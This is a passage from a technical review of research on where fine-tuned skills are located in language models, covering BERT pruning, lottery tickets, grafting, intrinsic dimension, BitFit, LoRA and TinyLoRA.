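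The surviving heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, and the surviving MLPs mostly in the middle, although fine-tuning changes the top layers most. These findings are compatible because a lower layer that fine-tuning barely changes can still supply information to all the layers above it. Merchant and colleagues' freezing experiment, in which BERT learned MNLI with most of its lower layers frozen but still in use, fits this explanation.

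The exact positions are less certain, partly because the method rescales the head scores within each layer. If all 12 heads in a layer matter equally, each gets a score of 1/√12, or about 0.29. If only one matters, it gets a score of 1 and the others get almost 0. Pruning by these scores therefore tends to keep more heads in layers where importance is evenly spread, even if those layers matter less overall. Moreover, magnitude pruning removed more weights from the early layers than from the later ones. But it removed 42% to 57% of the weights in every block, so neither method left the remaining heads or weights concentrated in the top layers.

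The heads that survive pruning vary with the seed, which is evidence against the idea that pretraining prepares a complete set of heads that every run must use. The heads and MLPs kept in each run preserved 90% of the unpruned model's performance, so a head missing from any one of these sets cannot be indispensable to the task in general. A given fine-tuned model might still hold the skill in a particular place, with that place differing between seeds. There could also be a small core that every run needs, as the results for CoLA and STS-B suggest.

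### More stable masks, less tied to the task

Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, pruned individual weights by magnitude and set a stricter standard, requiring subnetworks to come within one standard deviation of the full model's score. In earlier work on larger networks, researchers had found matching subnetworks only by resetting the weights to the values they had some way into training. For BERT, resetting them to their pretrained values was enough.

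| Task | Weights removed | Full BERT | Winning ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| QQP | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| SST-2 | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 |
| STS-B | 50% | 88.4 | 88.2 | 21.0 | 9.2 |
| CoLA | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

These scores require both the mask and the pretrained values. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves their distribution, gave only 70.1% on MNLI. The results agree with Prasanna and colleagues' for magnitude pruning, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Random masks probably do so much worse here than in structured pruning because deleting individual weights at random damages every head and MLP, whereas deleting whole heads leaves the others with their pretrained weights intact.

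Chen and colleagues then tested whether a mask found on one task would work for another. With 70% of the weights removed, masks from only three of the 11 source tasks did as well as the target task's own mask on more than two other tasks. When a loss of up to 2.5 points was allowed, masks from seven of the 11 transferred to at least half of the tasks. Masks from tasks with more training data tended to transfer better, but similarity between the tasks made no visible difference. The best mask came from BERT's pretraining task of predicting hidden words, and it matched the target task's own mask in every case.

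The masks for different downstream tasks had more than 90% of their pruned weights in common, even though their poor transfer seems to show that each task uses its own part of BERT. The overlap is probably because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the smallest weights afterwards are largely those that were smallest before. Removing the smallest pretrained weights, without training on any task, gave a mask that performed as well as the target task's own mask on four tasks, as many as the best downstream mask. Much of a magnitude mask therefore reflects pretraining, and masks for different tasks differ in only a small share of the weights, though that share is still millions of weights.

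Chen and colleagues were surprised that such similar masks transferred so badly, and that the word-prediction mask, which was less similar to the others, transferred so well. Overlap between two subnetworks is evidently a poor predictor of whether they can perform the same task.

### The same function in different parts

Two subnetworks that share few parts may also compute the same thing. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that linguistic information could lie in combinations of heads and MLPs, which their analysis of single heads would miss. Suppose a task requires BERT to compare the words of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Heads A and B can each carry the premise's words to the hypothesis, and MLPs C and D can each detect a match. Pruning might keep A and C in one run and B and D in another. The two subnetworks would share no parts but perform the same comparison, so the skill's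 function would be stable across runs even though its parts were not.

Studies of circuits in newer language models make this possibility more credible. A circuit is a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuit-discovery methods can find structurally different circuits that implement the same computation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so redundancy depends on the question as well as the model.

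The size of the parts also affects how stable and task-specific a circuit is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 study of five models, compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single MLP neurons. The component circuits were consistent across examples but not specific to a task, because circuits for different tasks shared largely the same MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were task-specific but varied between examples. A map can therefore be stable because it shows parts the model uses for every task, much as BERT's magnitude masks mostly reflect pretraining.

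Prasanna and colleagues compared the scores of BERT's different subnetworks but not their computations, so it is still uncertain whether the subnetworks share a function. Equal scores on ordinary test data would not show that they do. The BERTs that Ding and colleagues compared had all learned MNLI, but they differed widely on sentence pairs where word overlap is misleading. Testing the pruned subnetworks on the same pairs would show whether they had learned similar rules.

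Prasanna and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that GLUE tasks are easy enough for almost any large model to learn. This fits MNLI, where comparing words gives many of the right answers. But pretraining clearly helps, since the bad subnetworks did much better than the randomly initialised control.

### Many solutions near the pretrained weights

Researchers have also tested whether it matters which parameters training changes in larger models, without deleting any. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning left at least 68.5% of the parameters effectively unchanged in ten publicly released models. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using different random seeds. About 60% of the parameters that changed in one run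 also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, that overlap is 0.38, a little above the agreement between BERT's surviving heads.

Yet training can also succeed by changing parameters other than the ones it tends to change. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers, and allowed only a random 1% of the parameters to change. They tried 20 random selections, which hardly overlapped, and nearly all did as well as training the whole model. This does not show that any 1% contains the skill, because the model still used the other 99%. The result may not extend to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which changed nearly all parameters in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined.

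Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, dispensed with gradient training and added random noise to all of a model's weights at once. They define the density of solutions around the pretrained weights θ as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the score on a task, ε is the noise, and m is now the required improvement. With m set to zero, the density on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K rose from 0% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 64% for one with 32 billion. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

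If the noise had no real effect on a model's ability, about half of the altered models would equal or beat the original by luck. Part of the rise in these percentages may therefore mean only that larger models tolerate noise better. But the density also rose with model size when Gan and Isola required a gain of five points, which is harder to explain by luck. The altered models tended to improve on some tasks and get worse on others.

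To use these specialists, they sampled 5,000 altered models, kept the 50 that did best on 200 training examples, and took a vote among their answers to each problem. This raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3-Instruct from 64.8% to 85.0% on Countdown, compared with 66.8% from voting among repeated answers from the original model. Some of these gains come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, corrected answer formats added 19.0 points and newly correct solutions added 12.3.

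A single altered model is much less impressive than the vote. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) took the best of 1,000 random alterations of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The chosen model's test accuracy on GSM8K was 66.1%, against 61.5% for the original. On a harder set of mathematics problems it scored 39.8%, against 41.0% for the original, although it had scored five points above the original on the examples used to choose it. Choosing the best of many attempts exaggerates the gain, as it did with the best of BERT's 144 heads.

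*Neural Thickets* supports the view that a large pretrained model can acquire a skill through many different changes, so finding one change that works does not show that the skill had to be located where that change was made. It is weaker evidence about which parts a skill needs, because its method adds a little noise to every weight and removes none. It also does not explain why BERT's rejected heads learn so well, because Gan and Isola found no improvement from their method in the smallest GPT-2, which has about as many parameters as BERT-base.

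## Copying fine-tuned weights back into the pretrained model

Retraining a pruned BERT shows what its remaining parts can learn, but it may create the skill in a new place. To find where ordinary fine-tuning put a skill, researchers have to keep the fine-tuned values unchanged. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) copied a small selection of those values into the pretrained model, a method they call grafting.

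### Choosing what to copy

Let θ_pre be the pretrained parameters, θ_ft the fine-tuned ones, and γ a mask with a one for every parameter to copy. The grafted model is

γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

Suppose fine-tuning moves three parameters from (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) to (0.51, −0.35, 0.12). Grafting with the mask (0, 1, 0) gives (0.50, −0.35, 0.10), while pruning with the same mask gives (0, −0.35, 0). Pruning destroys pretrained knowledge that grafting preserves. When Panigrahi and colleagues replaced the pretrained values with zeros and did not retrain, even masks that kept 90% of the parameters failed to preserve the skill.

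They looked for a mask with few ones that gives the grafted model a low loss on the task. Gradient descent cannot adjust zeros and ones directly, so they gave each parameter a real number S and set

γ = γ_base ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ⊙ σ(S)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ_base is a starting mask that selects the parameters that fine-tuning changed most. The mask keeps its starting entry where σ(S) is near 0 and flips it where σ(S) is near 1. Every entry of σ(S) starts near 0, and 100 gradient steps then flip the mask entries that most reduce the loss. The starting mask selected 0.001% of the parameters and the final one up to 0.01%, so the search could add most of the parameters in the final region.

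### What 8,500 parameters recover

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They turned each input into a text with a blank and read the label from the word the model predicted there, so they needed no new classifier (grafting also worked with the usual classifier on the CLS vector). They froze the token embeddings, so a region of 0.01% contains fewer than 8,500 of the roughly 85 million parameters in the layers.

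The table gives results for models trained on 4,096 examples per class. Calibration error measures how much a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. If a model is 95% confident on a group of examples and gets 85% of them right, that group has an error of 10 points. The calibration error is the average across groups, weighted by their size.

| Tasks | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, grafted | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, grafted |
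|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six single-sentence tasks | 92.0 | 91.3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Six sentence-pair tasks | 84.3 | 80.9 | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| MNLI alone | 81.8 | 78.0 | 14.8 | 1.5 |

The grafts kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned score on all 12 of these tasks. With only 64 examples per class, they fell short of 95% on three of the 13 tasks, keeping 93% to 94%. GPT-2 needed a larger region, 0.05% of its parameters, and its grafts still kept just below 95% on three sentence-pair tasks.

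These percentages overstate the recovery because they include accuracy the pretrained model had before grafting. Copying a random 0.01% of the parameters barely changes the model, which then scored 77.8% on SST-2 and 50.7% on QNLI. Relative to these baselines, the learned graft recovered the whole gain on SST-2 but about 91% of it on QNLI. Enlarging the QNLI region a hundredfold, to 1% of the parameters, raised accuracy only from 84.7% to 86.5%, compared with 88.0% for the fully fine-tuned model. The rest of the improvement must depend on many small changes.

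A grafted model sometimes gives different answers from the fine-tuned model. On MNLI, the two models gave different labels for 13.6% of the test examples, although their accuracy differed by only 3.8 percentage points.

At this size, the learned regions did much better than regions made of the parameters that changed most during fine-tuning. Regions made of biases did not do well either, even though training only the biases, as BitFit does, works well. Parameters that can learn a task when trained alone therefore do not necessarily hold it after ordinary fine-tuning.

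For most tasks, the selected parameters were concentrated in the middle layers, whereas the comparisons of BERT before and after fine-tuning showed the largest changes near the top. Most of the selected parameters were in the attention values, the first half of the MLPs, or the normalisation parameters.

### Calibration and data from another source

Full fine-tuning reached 100% accuracy on the training examples, and its objective rewards higher confidence even on examples the model already gets right. The grafted models could not fit the training data perfectly, which probably explains much of their better calibration. Retraining only the selected region from its pretrained values kept most of the improvement in calibration. Low-rank and adapter methods with a similar number of trained parameters were much worse calibrated, but Panigrahi and colleagues trained those with a different optimiser,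 so the difference cannot be attributed to the choice of parameters alone.

They also tested models on data not used to train them. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, whereas MNLI and the older inference dataset SNLI pair two statements. They used only the entailment and contradiction labels for this test.

| Model trained on QNLI | QNLI | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters fine-tuned | 88.0 | 65.7 | 62.1 |
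| Grafted, 0.01% | 84.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 |
| Same region retrained | 87.4 | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| Biases only | 87.8 | 60.5 | 57.4 |

Retraining the region improved accuracy on QNLI but lost much of the advantage on the other datasets, so the advantage must depend on the copied values as well as their location. Grafting also helped when a model trained on opinions in news text was tested on reviews, but made almost no difference when a model trained on one set of reviews was tested on another.

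Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that grafting captures the "core" skill and leaves out peculiarities of the dataset. A simpler explanation is that the grafted model has stayed close to the pretrained one. Averaging all the pretrained and fine-tuned parameters also improved accuracy on new data. In one inference comparison, the best average scored 80.5% on the original task and 79.6% on the new one, while a graft scored 84.2% and 80.0%. Selecting parameters thus preserved more of the original skill but was hardly better on new data. None of these test sets isolates a particular shortcut, so the results cannot show whether grafting leaves out shortcuts.

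### Separate regions for separate tasks

Panigrahi and colleagues also trained one RoBERTa on eight datasets at once and learned a region for each. The regions barely overlapped, although similar tasks shared slightly more. Small regions would hardly overlap even by chance, since two random selections of 8,500 parameters from 85 million share fewer than one on average. What the regions do when copied is more informative. They measured this as the share of the multi-task model's improvement that a graft recovers:

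(P_graft − P_pre) / (P_multi − P_pre)

where each P is a model's accuracy on the task. A region usually helped only with its own task and a few related ones. Copying the regions for several tasks together recovered about 70% of the improvement on those tasks, although each region came from a separate search. Some of the sharing was less expected. The QNLI region helped with QQP, perhaps because both datasets contain questions. A region may therefore hold an adjustment to a kind of input as well as a skill.

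He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on 12 tasks and used larger regions, each with 1% of the parameters. Copying these regions back into the pretrained model recovered 99% of the fine-tuned models' average score. For most pairs of tasks, the shared parameters made up less than 5% of the two regions combined, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance. The regions for four sentiment tasks overlapped more, and fine-tuning changed their shared parameters in almost the same direction.

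He et al. then copied all 12 regions into one pretrained model, averaging where they overlapped. The combined model scored 75.9% on average, compared with 81.1% for the 12 separate models and 56.3% for a model made by simply averaging all their parameters. Keeping the regions small reduces interference between tasks but does not eliminate it.

The regions reportedly consist mostly of normalisation parameters, but this cannot be true by count, because RoBERTa-base has only about 37,000 such parameters in its layers and a 1% region contains about 850,000 parameters. The claim makes sense if it means that the search selected a larger share of the normalisation parameters than of the other kinds.

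Panigrahi and colleagues also used regions to prevent forgetting when a model learns tasks one after another. They trained RoBERTa on QNLI, then on news topics (AG News), then on SST-2.

| Method | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| One model, trained in sequence | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| One model, trained by region | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

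For each new task, they trained only the parameters in its region that were not in any earlier region. To test a task, they reset every later region to its pretrained values. Later training therefore cannot affect QNLI, whose 1.5-point loss comes from training so few parameters. The method's practical drawbacks are that it needs a separate fine-tuning run to find each region and must be told which task each input belongs to.

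### The optimiser decides whether a small graft exists

All these single-task RoBERTa results come from models trained with SGD. When Panigrahi and colleagues instead used AdamW, a version of the usual optimiser Adam, they found no small region that gave good performance on either of the two tasks they tested, SST-2 and QNLI. Grafting worked again when they added a penalty on parameter movement to the training loss:

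0.001 × Σ |θ − θ_pre|

The two optimisers had reached similar accuracy from the same pretrained model, so whether a few thousand parameters can hold the skill depends on the training run as well as the task. The 0.01% figure does not describe the typical fine-tuned model, because researchers seldom fine-tune language models with plain SGD.

This is probably because the optimisers set their step sizes differently. Suppose one parameter has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001. SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second. AdamW divides each gradient by its own recent size, so it moves both about equally. SGD therefore makes a few large changes that a mask can select, while AdamW spreads the change over many parameters.

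A later experiment on reinforcement learning supports this explanation. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics with four optimisers. AdamW changed about 9% of the parameters by more than a small threshold and SGD changed about 0.01%, yet their average scores were nearly the same. Adding momentum to SGD did not change its percentage, whereas an optimiser with adaptive step sizes but no momentum changed about 14% of the parameters. Adaptive step sizes therefore seem to be why AdamW changes more parameters than SGD. But reinforcement learning produces smaller and more uniform gradients than supervised fine-tuning, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

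Panigrahi and colleagues found one exception to the AdamW result. A model trained with AdamW on the eight datasets together had small task-specific regions without any penalty. They speculate that learning several tasks at once makes a model more likely to separate them, but did not test this.

If a skill depends on many small parameter changes, it may matter little exactly which ones are kept. In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept a random 1% of the changes that fine-tuning had made to BERT and scaled them up to compensate for the missing 99%. Multiplying by 100 would preserve the expected total effect on each unit, but it would also magnify the noise from the random choice.

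| Changes kept in BERT | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.3 | 56.2 |
| Random 1%, multiplied by 100 | 51.0 | 4.3 |
| Random 1%, factor chosen on validation data | 85.6 | 49.0 |
| Random 1%, after training with a penalty on movement | 88.2 | 57.2 |

For SST-2, the best scaling factor was about 30. Rescaling changes the fine-tuned values, so this is not strictly a graft, but it shows that a large enough random sample can reproduce most of a skill when scaled correctly. Without rescaling, Panigrahi and colleagues' random 1% grafts barely improved on the pretrained RoBERTa.

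### Finding a skill or building one

Searching for a mask is a form of training, since it uses labelled examples and gradients to lower the task loss. It may therefore assemble a skill from changes that did not work together in the fine-tuned model. Masks can create a skill even when the weights contain none. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) froze a network's random starting weights and trained only a mask that set some of them to zero. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) presents masking as a way to learn thousands of tasks with one fixed network and a different mask for each.

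A grafting mask is much smaller, but can still hold a lot of information. Choosing 8,500 parameters out of 85 million takes about 125,000 bits, while the labels of 8,192 sentiment examples contain at most 8,192 bits, so the mask could store every training label. Good test accuracy shows that the mask does more than memorise, but not that the search found an existing skill, since a skill built by the search would also generalise.

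The search's failure with AdamW is evidence that it does not build the whole skill. If it could build one from any large set of parameter changes, it should have succeeded there too. Panigrahi and colleagues also report that the regions found with different training samples for the same task overlap heavily, which suggests that fine-tuning itself makes some parameters especially useful. Random masks of the same size are a weaker control because they involve no search. A more direct control would run the same search on the parameter changes from an unrelated task to see whether it could build the skill from them.

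The region found by the search is not necessarily the only one that works. Panigrahi and colleagues compared their learned regions with the parameters to which the pretrained model's predictions were most sensitive. On SST-2, grafting the sensitive parameters gave 90.8% accuracy, close to the learned region's 92.4%, although the two regions shared only about 9% of their combined parameters. On QNLI, the sensitive parameters gave just 65.1%, so the choice of region mattered more for that task.

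Grafting tests only whether a region is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, researchers would reset only that region of the fine-tuned model to its pretrained values.

### A mask for one fact in one task

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* trained each mask on one fact, such as "Paris is the capital of France", in one task. The tasks included answering an open question, filling in a blank, choosing among four answers and judging a statement true or false. The models were instruction-tuned versions of OLMo and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the masks selected whole attention heads and MLP neurons. The study did no grafting, because the facts came from the model's general training and it had no earlier version to copy weights into.

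The training loss for a mask m has four parts:

L(m) = L_nec + L_suff + L_spec + βL_spar

- Necessity: with the selected components set to zero, the probability of the correct answer should fall to chance, which is 0.25 for a choice of four.
- Sufficiency: the researchers replace "France" in the prompt with meaningless letters, then restore the selected components' activations from the original prompt. The probability of "Paris" should return to its original value.
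- Specificity: neither intervention should affect other facts in the same task, or the same fact in other tasks.
- Sparsity: the mask should select as few components as possible.

The researchers evaluated the masks on wordings that they had not used in training them.

| Effect on accuracy | OLMo-2 7B, official languages | Gemma-2 27B, capitals and languages |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the target when its components are removed | 29–89% | 10–93% |
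| Change on other facts or tasks | at most 8% | at most 2% |
| Recovery on the target when its activations are restored | 69–102% | 49–100% |

The same fact therefore depended on different components in different tasks. The researchers initially prevented the masks for one fact from overlapping, but without that rule the masks still shared only about 5% of their neurons, compared with about 0.4% for random selections from the same layers.

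Testing on new wordings and facts rules out masks that work only for the training prompts. The researchers argue that it also rules out the result being an artefact of the search, but it does not show that the components found are the only ones that could support the fact. They acknowledge that they did not count the alternatives, and propose excluding the components already found and searching again.

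The masks also do not rule out a shared store of facts. The specificity term penalises any component whose removal damages several tasks, so the search avoids shared components even if they exist. Restoring activations does not settle the question either. The selected neurons might receive the fact from a shared store and pass it on in a form suited to one task, in which case the restored activations would already contain it.

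Evidence that does not depend on masks also points to some separation between tasks. The researchers followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of another model, OLMo-3 7B. If all tasks drew on one store, a fact the model could retrieve in one task should be available in any other task it had learned. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the fact was not available by the expected checkpoint.

They also tested the masks in a setting not used to train them, in which the model reasoned in writing before it answered. In Gemma-2 9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the components for that task cut accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging components from another task cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11–31% with reasoning. This second result may be partly because a longer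 answer gives the model more chances to make a mistake. That cannot explain why reasoning made the model less dependent on the task's own components, so those components are necessary mainly for answering directly.

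## Training only a few parameters

Researchers search for a mask after the model has learned the task. They can instead restrict the training itself by freezing nearly all of the pretrained model's parameters and training only a few. If the model still learns the task, a small change is enough to produce the skill, although unrestricted fine-tuning may change the model quite differently.

### Intrinsic dimension

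Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked for the smallest number of trained values that could teach BERT and RoBERTa a task. If θ₀ is the list of D pretrained parameters, they set

θ = θ₀ + Pz

and trained only z, a vector of d numbers that starts at zero. P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns. Suppose a model has three parameters, d is 1, and P is the column (0.2, −0.5, 0.1). Raising z to 0.1 then moves the parameters by 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01. Training can choose how far to move in this direction but cannot change the proportions. With a few hundred such directions, every parameter in the model can still move, but only in combinations that P allows.

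The intrinsic dimension of a task, for a given model, is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. Random directions give only an upper limit, since well-chosen directions might reach the same score with a smaller d. For RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, storing P for d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured random transform that avoids storing P in full. In the version that worked best, some of the d numbers scaled the change in each layer.

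| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

These counts include whatever the new classifier had to learn. The 90% threshold is lenient for MRPC, however, because a model that always answers "same" is right 68% of the time. If full fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy, the threshold is 81%. Full fine-tuning would then gain 22 points over that baseline, and training the 207 numbers would gain 13, or about 60% as much.

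Larger models tended to need fewer trainable parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues found this trend on MRPC across eight model families, which also differed in their pretraining, because training one design at many sizes was too expensive. They also pretrained one RoBERTa-base from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six datasets every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell throughout the 200,000 steps, even though pretraining included none of those tasks, and it was higher for harder tasks. The researchers interpret pretraining as a kind of compression, after which a model needs only a short additional description to perform a typical language task.

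Random directions can work because many different parameter values give a low loss. In three-dimensional space, a random line through a given starting point will almost certainly cross a given plane, which imposes one condition on the coordinates, but miss a given line, which imposes two. In general, a random search space needs about as many dimensions as the target has conditions. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, apply this reasoning to the set of parameter values that give a low loss. The loss of a trained network typically rises steeply in only a few directions, so this set is wide and a modest number of random directions can reach it. Training should therefore begin to succeed abruptly as d, the number of random directions, passes a threshold, as earlier experiments had found.

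Their formula assumes the loss is quadratic near the starting point, and predicts the threshold from how steep the loss is in each direction and where the solution lies. Two tasks with equally steep losses and equally distant solutions can need different values of d if one solution lies mainly along steep directions and the other along flat ones. On this account, a low intrinsic dimension means that a great many parameter settings perform the task, but it doesn't identify any particular one.

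### Biases and low-rank additions

Most steps in BERT multiply a vector by a weight matrix and then add a fixed vector called the bias. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only the biases and the new classifier. BERT-base has about 100,000 bias values, or 0.09% of its parameters.

| Trained parts of BERT-base | RTE | CoLA | MNLI | QQP | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
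| Everything | 70.5 | 56.4 | 83.5 | 87.1 | 82.3 |
| All biases (0.09%) | 72.3 | 58.8 | 81.4 | 84.0 | 82.4 |
| Query and first MLP biases (0.04%) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 81.1 |
| Random parameters (0.09%) | 62.9 | 54.1 | 78.3 | 82.4 | 78.5 |
| Classifier only | 56.9 | 31.9 | 42.4 | 62.4 | 62.1 |

Training only the biases worked as well as full fine-tuning on average. It did better on small datasets such as RTE and CoLA, and two to three points worse on MNLI and QQP, which have several hundred thousand examples each. Ben-Zaken and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on increasing portions of the question-answering dataset SQuAD: training the biases did better with less data, and full fine-tuning did better with more. Training randomly chosen parameters worked less well than training the biases, but still gave about four-fifths of the average gain over training the classifier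 alone.

One set of biases never moved. Adding a bias b to token j's key kⱼ changes the token's attention score for a query q to

q · (kⱼ + b) = q · kⱼ + q · b

The extra term is the same for every token, and adding a constant to all the inputs of a softmax doesn't change its output. The key biases therefore have no effect on the model's output and receive no gradient. The query biases and those in the first half of the MLP changed most, and training only these two sets lowered the average score by only about a point.

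Ben-Zaken and colleagues see their results as evidence that fine-tuning mostly exposes knowledge from pretraining instead of teaching new linguistic knowledge. But full fine-tuning does not necessarily put a skill in the biases, since Panigrahi and colleagues found that grafting them worked poorly.

The low-rank method, *LoRA* (2021), leaves each weight matrix W frozen and trains an addition made of two thin matrices:

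W′ = W + BA

For one of BERT-base's 768 × 768 attention matrices at rank 8, B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768. Together they contain 12,288 trained numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. The method reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. It matched or exceeded full fine-tuning on the four model types in the original tests.

A low-rank change is small in a different sense from a sparse one. The product BA usually alters all 589,824 entries of the matrix, but every row of the change is a weighted sum of the same eight rows. Adding 0.001 to every entry is a change of rank 1, the lowest possible. Adding 0.001 only to the 768 entries on the diagonal alters 0.13% of the matrix but has the full rank of 768. A change to few parameters therefore need not have low rank, and a low-rank change need not be confined to any particular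 set of parameters.

### Learning mathematics with 13 numbers

Even at rank 1, low-rank training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 involves about 3 million numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed a variant called TinyLoRA that can go down to a single one. It begins with the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, which splits the matrix into simple operations. Each of these measures how far the input points in one direction and writes a proportional amount in another. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest operations, described by the matrices U, Σ and V, and changes W to

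W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. All the weight matrices in the model can share the same u numbers, so 13 numbers can alter every layer. They can only strengthen, weaken or mix the two operations that each matrix already performs most strongly.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 school math problems of GSM8K in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote four solutions to each problem, and training made the ones with the correct final answer more likely. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce given solutions word by word.

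| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised training needed 100 to 1,000 times as many trained numbers to reach the same performance.

The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%, a score taken from a different study. Against that baseline, training 13 parameters would add only about three points. Scores on GSM8K can depend on the prompt and how the model formats its answer, so part of the 15-point gain may have come from learning the expected format.

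Reinforcement learning on harder problems raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1% when training 13 parameters, 53.2% when training 196, and 55.2% when training all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters thus gave about two-thirds of the full gain. The 40.3% and 55.2% scores also came from the other study, and any difference in testing would affect that fraction.

Smaller models needed more trained parameters. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, training 16 parameters gave 29% of the full gain and training 252 gave 80%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case fine-tuning would have had less to add.

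They suggest that reinforcement learning needs to train so few parameters because its signal is simpler. A model that imitates a written solution has to fit the author's wording as well as the mathematics, and nothing in the data separates the two. A reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so over many attempts the irrelevant differences between solutions cancel out.

The comparison also varied the source of the solutions, since reinforcement learning used the model's own and supervised training used someone else's. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the effects of training method and solution source separately on science questions, without restricting the number of trained parameters. They sampled answers from the model and trained it only on the correct ones, which is effectively supervised training on its own text. This changed the model's output probabilities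 about as little as ordinary reinforcement learning did. Training on outside answers changed them more, even when wrong answers were included as negative examples. Supervised training on a model's own correct solutions might therefore also work with very few trained parameters, but Morris and colleagues did not test it.

### Written steps reduce the number needed

The intrinsic dimension of a task also depends on the text the model must learn to write. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B on the same GSM8K problems with 14 different styles of solution. For each style, they fitted low-rank additions of many sizes and recorded the smallest that reached a set accuracy on the training problems, using the same threshold for every style.

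| Text the model learned to write | Trained parameters needed | Test accuracy with full training |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 5,246 million | 14.9% |
| One or two sentences of reasoning | 3.9 million | 59.0% |
| The same with four irrelevant steps | 2,730 million | 41.3% |
| Unrestricted reasoning by a larger Gemma | 2.1 million | 67.5% |
| A program, which a computer then runs | 1.5 million | 62.8% |

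(The first figure exceeds the size of the model because, at full rank, B and A are each as large as the matrix they modify.)

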